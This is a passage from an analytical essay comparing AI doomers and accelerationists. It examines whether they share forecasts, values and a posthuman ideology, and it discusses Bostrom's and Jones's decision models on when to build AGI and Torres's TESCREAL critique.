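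Unstated premises are a bigger difficulty. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated, assuming that the speaker was coherent. They supplied 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with fewer than 10% of the facts and forecasts. A model inferring a stranger's values may well choose conventional ones, which would make opponents look more alike than they are. Koçak and colleagues answer that the same method did detect disagreement about values in the debate over AI companions, where evaluations made up about a third of the clashes. They add that Rosenberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion by having opponents argue for weeks, which gave them plenty of time to reveal hidden values.

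The guests are also a peculiar sample, because Fridman chose them and they mostly make technical arguments. Koçak and colleagues call the two sides "boomers" and "doomers", but an optimist about existential risk needn't be an accelerationist. The roboticist Sergey Levine counts as a boomer for saying that current dangers come from unreliable systems and human misuse more than from AI that is too capable, a view close to White's. So the study measures disagreement between people who fear extinction and everyone who doesn't, including some people the critics place far from both camps.

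### Fewer shared forecasts, more shared values

These results weaken the first premise of the argument from shared forecasts, that doomers and accelerationists expect the same future, because people who disagree about existential risk clash mainly over forecasts and causes. In the podcasts, ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was one of the most common optimistic arguments.

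White and Doctorow could define the ideology by the capability forecast alone, which most doomers and many accelerationists share. But it would then include the nine superforecasters, most of the institute's panel and anyone else who thinks AGI is likely this century. We would learn very little about someone from knowing that they shared an ideology with Yudkowsky, Verdon and the median superforecaster.

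The same results also give the critics some support. Accelerationists call doomers a cult, and doomers say accelerationists are willing to gamble with everyone's lives. If Koçak and colleagues are right, many of these opponents want the same things and would move towards each other if they agreed on the facts. That fits Torres's description of a "family dispute" better than either camp's description of the other.

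But White and Torres also share the value that the study found in both LeCun and Yampolskiy, that human extinction is unacceptable. Torres needs evidence of a much more specific hope for posthumans, and the study didn't look for it. Koçak and colleagues compared opponents on existential risk, jobs and relationships, but not on AI and human identity, meaning and purpose, which was the second most common subject in the interviews.

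A person's P(doom) also reflects their values, because it depends on what they count as doom. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not everyone would regard it as bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. Narayanan gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. He evidently doesn't count this as doom, since he puts doom at zero. Someone who shared his forecast but did count it as doom would have a P(doom) of at least 5%.

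## Can people who accept the same forecast reasonably want opposite policies?

Doomers and accelerationists disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, but settling that question would not necessarily make them want the same policies. People who agree on every probability can still want opposite things, because a forecast describes what an action will lead to, not how desirable that outcome is.

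### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moralists kept moving from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. His point also applies to statements about what will be. Even accurate forecasts don't imply that anyone should do anything unless they are combined with a premise about values.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a forecast without the value judgment needed to support a ban. The omission is easy to miss because nearly everybody thinks that everyone dying would be bad. But a ban has drawbacks too. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since age and disease will kill everyone now alive. To choose a policy, someone who accepts both forecasts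 has to judge how much worse it is for humanity to die all at once than one at a time.

Verdon's argument from thermodynamics has a wider gap between its claims about the universe and its conclusion about what people should do. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted under the name Beff, he relies on work by the physicist Jeremy England, counts capitalism as a form of intelligence, and writes that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe". Torres objects in Truthdig that England's theory is highly speculative, but Verdon's argument would fail even if the theory were certain. A reader of the notes imagines a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. The doctor may be right about where the nitrogen and phosphorus will go, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

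Verdon's premises could support the opposite policy. Writing as Beff Jezos, he says that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored". Someone who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic could accept that claim and give it as the reason not to build such intelligence.

Verdon could repair the argument by adding that it is good for the universe to contain more intelligence, whatever that intelligence is made of. He comes close to this in his notes, where he disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. But people can reject that premise without disputing any physics.

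### Ten points of risk

Suppose two people agree that building AGI now carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything at stake, and that waiting would cut the risk to 10%. Waiting has a cost, which is some fraction *d* of the value at stake. Building now preserves 80% of the value on average, and waiting preserves 90% of whatever the delay leaves. So waiting is better when

(1 − *d*) × 0.9 > 0.8

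which is true when *d* is below one-ninth, or about 11%.

The first person counts only people who are alive today. For them, the greatest benefit of AGI would be medicine that stops ageing, and anyone who dies during the wait will miss it. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, so about 15% of the people she cares about would die during a twenty-year wait. Waiting then preserves 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5%, of the people alive today, and she should build now.

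The second person counts all future generations equally. Twenty years is a negligible part of a future that could last for billions of years, so he puts *d* near zero. Waiting preserves almost 90%, so he should wait. The two agree about the danger, the length of the wait and the medicine, but they should choose opposite policies because they disagree about who counts.

This happens only within a certain range. If the wait took five years, the first person would put *d* below 4%, and both would wait.

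### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has worked out both positions. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like a very strong argument for speed. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With computers built around each star, a civilisation could simulate about 10³⁸ human lives every century, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

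Bostrom then argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth that delay. He concludes that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

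The same essay concludes that people who care only about those who already exist should favour speed more, because they have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom put numbers on that trade-off 23 years later. In the simplest version of his 2026 model, people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when

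(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. The table gives some of the waits that maximise life expectancy. Progress of 10% a year means each year's research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Safety progress | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 95% |
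|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% a year | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |

More elaborate versions account for the likelihood that researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to study. In these versions, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Neither camp supports this policy, since doomers want to pause before anyone has the system and accelerationists don't want to pause.

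The waits are short partly because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The real rate is less than a third of that, since most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If we put a realistic rate for the coming decade into the same equations, the 8-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years. So even people who agree about AI and care only about those alive today can reach very different policies by treating death rates differently.

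### What a life expectancy leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls AI accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for it. Yet he agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence could well kill everyone and that a successful one would offer excellent prospects of radical life extension. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to lose from delay than most people. His objections are about values. He cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out. He thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

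Bostrom and Häggström therefore come close to being a real example of two people who share a forecast but disagree about policy, though Bostrom doesn't present the paper as his final view. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Some readers took the paper as a recommendation anyway. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in his newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

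Other critics doubt that even existing people want what the model assumes. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit said ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity on a tiny chance of immortality. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everybody became infertile but lived out their lives happily. He was confident they would call it a catastrophe, although it would count as no loss in Bostrom's model because nobody alive would die sooner.

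Another commenter replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since birth rates are falling and emissions keep rising. He also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This dispute is partly factual, about what people value, but settling it would not settle the policy question, because someone could still think most people value the wrong things.

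### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studied a different value judgement in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). In his model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a risk of ending humanity. Society chooses when to stop.

Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI carries a 1% yearly risk of death, the expected loss from running it for another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. In general, with growth *g* and yearly risk *δ*, they should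 stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g* / *δ*.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists write as *γ*. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise it above. Jones finds the following:

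| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years to run AI at 1% risk a year | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% |

Both rows of the table assume the same forecast of growth and danger, and differ only in how much people value being very rich. In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. In the second, it stops once consumption has risen by 57%.

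Jones then considers a single gamble in which people either adopt AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopt it. With *γ* at 2, adopting it is worth a risk of up to 4.9% if it brings 10% growth a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because of the ceiling on well-being. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, and it offsets the risk of death directly.

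Jones also finds that giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't improve life expectancy. But if AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, since future people would live longer too.

In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, caring about the future makes people cautious. The conclusions differ because Bostrom compares settling the universe now with settling it later, while Jones's gamble is a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. A person who counts all future generations could consistently wait a million years to make AI safer and still take a huge risk if the only alternative were a permanent ban. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024),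 in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses, and a pause was best under some settings in corrected code released in August 2025.

Jones's and Bostrom's models also rest on the value judgement that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people instinctively disagree, and that following their instincts could mean accepting less risk.

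People's circumstances matter as well as their values. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people have more reason to gamble, and Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick. Under Jones's formula, if the risk is 2% a year, an average American should never start running AI, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. But with *γ* at 2, anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year should keep running it. Most people in the world might therefore favour faster development than people in rich countries would. But Bostrom notes that people can care about others who are younger or older than themselves, so their own interests needn't decide their views.

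### How far forecasts narrow the choice

Even so, a person's values can't make every policy reasonable. Yudkowsky couldn't hold his forecast and sensibly campaign for a race to AGI. If *p*₀ is the risk of building now and *p*₁ the risk after waiting, then waiting is better when

*d* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁)

The table applies this to the two people from the earlier example, with some other forecasts.

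| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Waiting is better if *d* is below | Counts only the living (*d* = 15%) | Counts all generations (*d* near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 90% | Wait | Wait |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | Build | Wait |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Build | Wait |
| 20% | 20% or more | Never | Build | Build |

In the first row, both people wait because the forecast outweighs a large difference in their values. Similarly, when Jones doubles the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the best length of time to run AI falls to zero at every level of risk aversion he tries, even for the person who would have run it for 40 years. He chose both risks as illustrations, but neither is far-fetched, so disagreeing about a single percentage point of risk can matter more than disagreeing about the value of wealth.

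Still, hardly any forecast short of certainty rules out a policy. According to Bostrom's table, if safety research makes no progress, people should launch at once even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 more years averages 70 years and they have only 40 left. Most people would find that mad, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year, the advice at 95% changes to never launching. But someone who would take the gamble needn't be mistaken about AI.

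A doomer could also join a race to build AGI without changing his mind about the danger if he believed that somebody else was certain to build it and would be less careful. His choice would then also depend on another forecast, about what rivals will do.

Accelerationists' conclusions also depend on their forecasts. If the risk is exactly zero, waiting has no benefit. But Verdon puts it at "zero or near zero", and the third row shows that near zero isn't low enough to rule out waiting for someone who counts all generations equally. If the future would last a billion years, halving a 0.1% risk would justify a delay of up to 500,000 years, or 0.05% of that future. An accelerationist with those values needs to show either that waiting wouldn't reduce the risk or that it brings dangers of its own. Verdon argues the second, and Truthdig quotes him as saying that "stagnation is far more dangerous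 than growth" and that "deceleration is the real killer". If he is right, his case belongs in the last row, where everyone builds now whatever their values.

Some accelerationists reject the longtermist values instead. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for treating AI like other policy questions, such as housing or medicine, without giving extinction special moral weight. By that standard, the living and their descendants over the next few decades matter most, and a small risk may be worth taking for faster progress.

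The forecast that doomers and accelerationists most clearly share is that machines will soon outdo people at most intellectual work. This makes the choice between building and waiting urgent, but it doesn't determine any of the three numbers in the formula: how dangerous AGI is, how much safer it would be later, and how much we would lose by waiting. Knowing someone's P(doom) helps more, especially when it is very high. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the median estimate among the most worried participants was 20%. At that level, two people can agree about the danger and still reasonably disagree about whether to build.

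## Do the two camps want the same future?

People can agree about the danger of AI and still want opposite policies, because they value different things. Torres thinks the reverse is true of doomers and accelerationists, who disagree about danger and policy but hope for the same future. This is the strongest of the critics' four arguments because it is about values.

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres judges whether people belong to the movement by whether they believe we *ought* to create at least one posthuman species. The posthumans might be AIs that replace us or radically altered versions of ourselves.

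One reader of the essay replied that the belief already has a name, transhumanism. Torres defends the acronym as a record of the belief's history, but the claim is easier to assess in the reader's terms. Yudkowsky and Verdon share an ideology if both are transhumanists of some kind. Yudkowsky plainly is, and has spoken of a "glorious transhumanist future". Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and he and a colleague say e/acc differs from transhumanism in having no particular allegiance to biological life. Torres answers in Truthdig that most transhumanists have no such allegiance either.

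### What Yudkowsky and Verdon have said

Torres writes that Yudkowsky and Verdon both want conscious digital minds to spread through the galaxies, drawing power from Dyson swarms, which are clouds of solar collectors around stars. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky insists the superintelligence leading this expansion must share human values, and Verdon does not insist on this.

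Torres writes in the 2026 essay that Verdon has repeatedly said he has no problem with superintelligence supplanting humanity, but quotes no such statement. The remarks Torres quoted in 2023 are milder. Verdon wants to minimise the risk "to life itself, as a whole" rather than to humanity in particular, and he and his colleague think the worst outcome would be for the universe to lose consciousness altogether. They also want humanity to spread beyond the Earth, and they favour policies that increase the population. These hopes are compatible with the end of *Homo sapiens* but don't require it.

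In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Torres reports what Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024. Yudkowsky said he didn't mind "being replaced by a better organism", but he worried that the replacement wouldn't be better.

Yudkowsky gave a more startling answer to Daniel Faggella, who thinks humanity should create a "worthy successor" to replace it. He said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. The remark probably comes from *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview on Faggella's podcast The Trajectory that the directory Podm8 dates to January 2025. Torres's review includes Yudkowsky's caveat that this isn't the trade-off we face,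 but adds that he would make it "happily", a word that isn't in the quotation. The 2026 essay leaves out the caveat.

The caveat hardly weakens the quotation as evidence of Yudkowsky's values, because an imaginary trade-off shows what someone cares about even if he never faces it. His answer shows that he doesn't put the survival of our species above everything else. It also shows what he would demand in exchange for giving that up, and he expects that a superintelligence built now would probably provide none of it.

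Torres also quotes a question-and-answer session Yudkowsky gave in early 2023, after an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. A host asked how humanity might come to live alongside a superintelligence in a hundred years. According to the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky predicted that if humans were alive at all, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them". He then wondered whether having ordinary human children would be ethical once parents could have transhuman ones. He imagined a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers that run on sunlight, and suggested that people might clear everyone off the Earth and keep it as a park.

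Torres's accounts differ from the transcript in three places:

- **People now alive.** Yudkowsky saw the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. Torres's review quotes this. In the 2026 essay, Torres writes only that Yudkowsky thinks it may be unethical to keep biological humans around.
- **The park.** Yudkowsky began his suggestion with "maybe" and talked of clearing people off the planet. In the 2026 essay this becomes a suggestion that humans "should be wiped off Earth".
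- **Who agrees.** Yudkowsky said that this future had always been the point for everyone who had been in the field a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." He also said that some of his friends strongly disagreed with him about human children. Torres's review omits both remarks and attributes the hope to everyone in the AI safety camp.

The transcript still supports much of Torres's case. Even in Yudkowsky's gentler version, *Homo sapiens* might shrink to only the people who chose to stay as they are.

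In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They say that anyone who would kill the people standing in the way of a grand future is like a supervillain. But they also think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that a civilisation stuck forever with the values of the 21st century would be dystopian.

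Torres argues that the two men care only about what scholars call final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. On this reading, they don't mind terminal extinction, in which our species dies out whether or not it leaves such descendants. That is hard to reconcile with their website. They may consistently think that killing everyone would be a terrible loss, but that it would be worth it in Faggella's imaginary case.

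Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their hopes. In the book they write that humanity could decide not to build superintelligence, but a 2024 report from their institute, MIRI, calls never building smarter-than-human systems "tragic". Someone who read only the book could well get the wrong impression. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the topic didn't seem important to the book's core argument, and they discuss it openly on the book's website, so "hiding" is too strong.

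### Faster on almost everything else

Like accelerationists, doomers also want most technology to advance quickly. Someone asked on Twitter whether there was an "e/acc for everything but" nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear calls himself a techno-optimist and is "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are "ardent fans of most technology" and oppose red tape and the precautionary principle, the rule that innovators should hold back a technology until they can show it is safe.

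The two camps agree about most technologies, but they disagree about AGI, which both consider more important than the others. By their own standards, this disagreement matters more than their agreement about the rest.

Enthusiasm for technology is also different from wanting posthumans, since many people would like cheaper electricity and a cure for cancer but don't want to leave their bodies. *varieties of doom*, an essay about the rationalists, claims they are driven less by an interest in technological progress, such as flying cars or nuclear power plants, than by the old quest to defeat death. It recalls Yudkowsky's remark that medieval peasants thought of heaven as rest because they toiled ceaselessly, and argues that rationalists, who are always in a hurry, likewise dream of an unhurried future in which nobody has to fear death.

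If this is right, Bensinger's joke exaggerates how much the camps have in common, because Verdon wants growth and the rationalists want time. But the same point also supports Torres's argument, since a being that never dies is a standard example of a posthuman.

### How big is the remaining difference?

The table compares what Yudkowsky, Verdon and Torres think of four possible futures. Verdon's view of the third is as Torres reports it.

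| Future | Yudkowsky | Verdon | Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | A tragic waste | Stagnation | The right choice |
| Superintelligence shares human values and helps people become posthuman | The goal | Welcome | The end of our species |
| Conscious AIs with alien values replace humanity | A tragedy | Acceptable | The end of our species |
| Unconscious AIs replace humanity | A wasteland | The worst outcome | The end of our species |

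Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree only about the third future. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that the third and fourth would be terrible, but agrees with Verdon only about the fourth. Yudkowsky, the doomer, is again between Verdon, the accelerationist, and Torres, the critic, though closer to Verdon.

There is a good argument that the disagreement over the third future is small. Torres, who values our species as an end in itself, points out that it dies out if somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, and also if somebody builds one that works as Yudkowsky hopes. Someone who wants humanity to stay human therefore has to oppose both camps, and the camps' dispute about the successors' values comes second.

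People who want the same long-term future may still disagree about whether people alive today should survive the transition to it. Yudkowsky would let people who are alive now stay as they are, if they wanted to. According to Torres, Michael Druggan, a former employee of Musk's company xAI, thinks we shouldn't oppose a superintelligence even if its arrival requires killing every human. Torres's 2026 essay imagines a party whose guests include Druggan and Jeffrey Ladish, who wants a superintelligence that lets people become digital if they wish and leaves everyone else in peace. Torres calls the guests' differences "relatively small variations" on one vision, but one of those differences is whether it would be acceptable to kill the eight billion people alive today.

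People who run technology companies have disagreed on this question. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a New York Times account of an argument between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected people to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a speciesist, someone who favours humans over digital life.

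Others in AI have expressed views like Page's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the machine-learning technique reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all. Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who says he meets many people in AI who believe that "it would be good to wipe out people". Lanier's evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that Druggan's view isn't unique. Most of the public would say that these people and the doomers have enormously different values.

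It is less clear that Verdon belongs with Druggan, because part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about facts. In his notes on e/acc, Verdon writes that we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences, because minds without consciousness would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence may well not be conscious. Even if it were, they doubt it would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, so they expect it to leave the galaxies "empty and lifeless". If Verdon came to agree, his own values would give him a strong reason to stop, since the loss of consciousness is what he fears most.

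Yudkowsky remarked in 2023 that he and Verdon didn't seem to disagree about which actions cause which outcomes, so it was unclear what they would debate. But Verdon's claim about zombies shows that they do disagree about outcomes. A similar question came up when Shapira debated a writer called Lumpenspace, who thinks it would be good for AI to supersede humanity. Shapira identified their core disagreement as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Lumpenspace doubts that a superintelligence would spend its time making paperclips, because it would find that boring.

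So if Verdon and Yudkowsky agreed about the facts, they might want much the same thing. This supports Torres's claim about their values and fits the finding of Koçak and colleagues that people who disagree about existential risk differ mainly over causes and forecasts.

Some longtermists have another reason for caution that Verdon doesn't share. *Unpicking Extinction* explains that Bostrom wants to avoid early extinction partly to preserve "option value". He argues that we don't yet know what humanity should become, so we should put off irreversible changes until we are wiser. Someone who reasons this way may like the idea of posthumans but be willing to wait for them, and might eventually decide against them.

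A debate in January 2026 showed how far people who share the posthuman ideal can disagree. Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Max More, the founder of Extropianism, were all prominent on the early Extropians' mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account by a self-described hardline supporter of AI, reports that More stressed the risk of *not* using AGI, since everyone alive is dying of old age. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would count the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Vita-More said that they had all known each other for decades and weren't aligned.

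More argues that delaying AGI will kill people, while Yudkowsky argues that rushing it will kill everyone. Both want to live to see the posthuman future. If Torres is right, they share an ideology, but that ideology doesn't settle whether to risk a war over data centres.

### A comparison of three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the camps using one text from each, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for doomers and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for accelerationists. It also includes the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, to represent people who study the harm AI does now.

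They asked the same questions of each text, on four subjects:

1. The future: what will society look like, and is AI a solution, a threat or a source of progress?
2. Social order and values: who will win and lose, and do the writers emphasise efficiency, fairness or control?
3. Science and technology: is AI part of a long history of progress or a break with it?
4. Determinism and agency: is AI's course inevitable, or can people change it?

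MIRI and Andreessen have sharply different views of the future. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and treats survival as the condition for anything better. Andreessen hopes that intelligence, energy and abundance will keep increasing one another until scarcity ends, and he sees stagnation as the enemy. The two also disagree about who can change the outcome. MIRI relies on governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development, while Andreessen relies on entrepreneurs and markets and regards regulators as obstacles.

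The same study could support Torres, because MIRI and Andreessen look more alike next to DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI and Andreessen debate how to steer powerful systems, whereas DAIR asks whether anyone should build them at all, and for whom. DAIR wants communities to help design technology, to be paid for taking part in research, and to be free to refuse a harmful system even when it is feasible. This contrast is a little unfair to MIRI, which wants to stop people building the most powerful systems because they are unsafe, but DAIR also objects that the wrong people are in charge.

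Oldenburg and Papyshev also found that all three texts are deterministic. Each predicts a fixed future, whether extinction, prosperity through markets or deeper inequality, unless people adopt its remedy. This similarity can't show that doomers and accelerationists share a distinctive ideology, because the text from Gebru's institute is deterministic too.

The study can't settle much on its own. Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a "snapshot" and read only one text per group, and Andreessen may not speak for Verdon. They also sorted the groups by how each assesses risk, so they were bound to find a large disagreement about risk. The more serious problem for this question is that they read public manifestos, and Torres complains that doomers leave their posthuman hopes out of what they write for the public. If they had compared Verdon's notes with Yudkowsky's remarks on Bankless, they would have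 found more agreement about the distant future.

### Doomers who don't want posthumans

Torres's test excludes many people who fear superintelligence, including Torres. In the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone by default, but doesn't think anyone is close to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. Torres disagrees, and quotes Yampolskiy, who compares guaranteeing that a system will stay safe while it keeps rewriting itself to building a perpetual-motion machine. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, as do groups such as Stop AI, and would rather spend the money on ecosystems, poverty and health care.

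Other people who fear superintelligence give reasons that have nothing to do with posthumans. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested in 2025 that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would look after people less intelligent than itself. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, has said he changed direction in 2023 partly because he was no longer sure his grandson would have a life in twenty years. These statements don't prove that either man would reject a posthuman future, but they also aren't evidence that either wants to create one, which Torres's test requires.

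Some opponents of superintelligence are openly hostile to the posthuman ideal. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The other signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, and Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former adviser to Donald Trump. Earlier that year, the Vatican criticised transhumanism and posthumanism in its note *Antiqua et nova* for treating the body as an obstacle rather than as part of who a person is. Bannon's show has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose job is to attack transhumanism.

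Faggella's podcast about what should come after humanity has also featured guests who don't want humanity to give way. The directory that dates Yudkowsky's interview also lists "A Human-First AI Future", a December 2024 interview with Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people simply don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

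Sympathy for posthumans can even make a person less of a doomer. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence could well cause human extinction, but he is less certain of it. One reason is that a superintelligence might itself be humanity, or preserve much of what is worth preserving in it, and so be our "worthy descendants". The other is that people might be able to design one that is humble and cautious. Judging by their statements, Hinton and Bengio are less open to successors than Schwitzgebel is.

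Some accelerationists also fail the test. Martin Casado appears to think superintelligence is impossible, and David Sacks expects people to keep setting AI's goals. Both can oppose regulation without wanting any kind of successor.

Nobody seems to have good numbers on how many people in either camp meet the test. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word for the same reason people don't announce that they believe the Earth is round. A reader who applied Torres's definition guessed that transhumanists make up 5 to 10% of adults in Silicon Valley and fewer than 20% of employees at technology companies. Neither cites a survey, and AI Impacts had none for its claim that safety researchers hope for a technological utopia.

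Converse found that most followers pick up only parts of their leaders' beliefs, which is a reason to doubt the higher estimate. Yudkowsky's phrase "the whole old crew" fits this pattern, since it describes the people who joined when the field was tiny and its ideas came from the Extropians. Researchers who joined after ChatGPT may have done so only because they were worried about the danger.

In 2023 Torres wrote that doomers and accelerationists "are just variants of the TESCREAL movement". By the test Torres now uses, this is true of Yudkowsky, Verdon and other leaders who say they want posthumans, but not of Bannon or Torres. Applying the test to most people who fear superintelligence would require asking them what they hope for.

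## Does agreement on policy follow agreement on forecasts?

Whether people expect AGI soon does not reliably predict which laws they want, as the positions of four well-known people show. An ideology should at least commit people to a political program, so a shared forecast is not enough to make one.

### Four positions

Yudkowsky expects superintelligence and wants governments to prevent it. In spring 2026 he argued on LessWrong that only law can prevent extinction. He also argued there, on 4 May, that humanity gets a single try at superintelligence, an argument Shapira (2026) discussed four days later in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

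Verdon also expects machines to surpass us, and wants them sooner. In April 2026 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published his debate with Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress (*Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026). Verdon argued for pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, according to the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Ben Goertzel, whom Shapira interviewed in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, takes a similar position. He helped to organise AGI as a field in the 2000s, discussed the subject with Yudkowsky in its early days, and expects superintelligence to be good for humanity.

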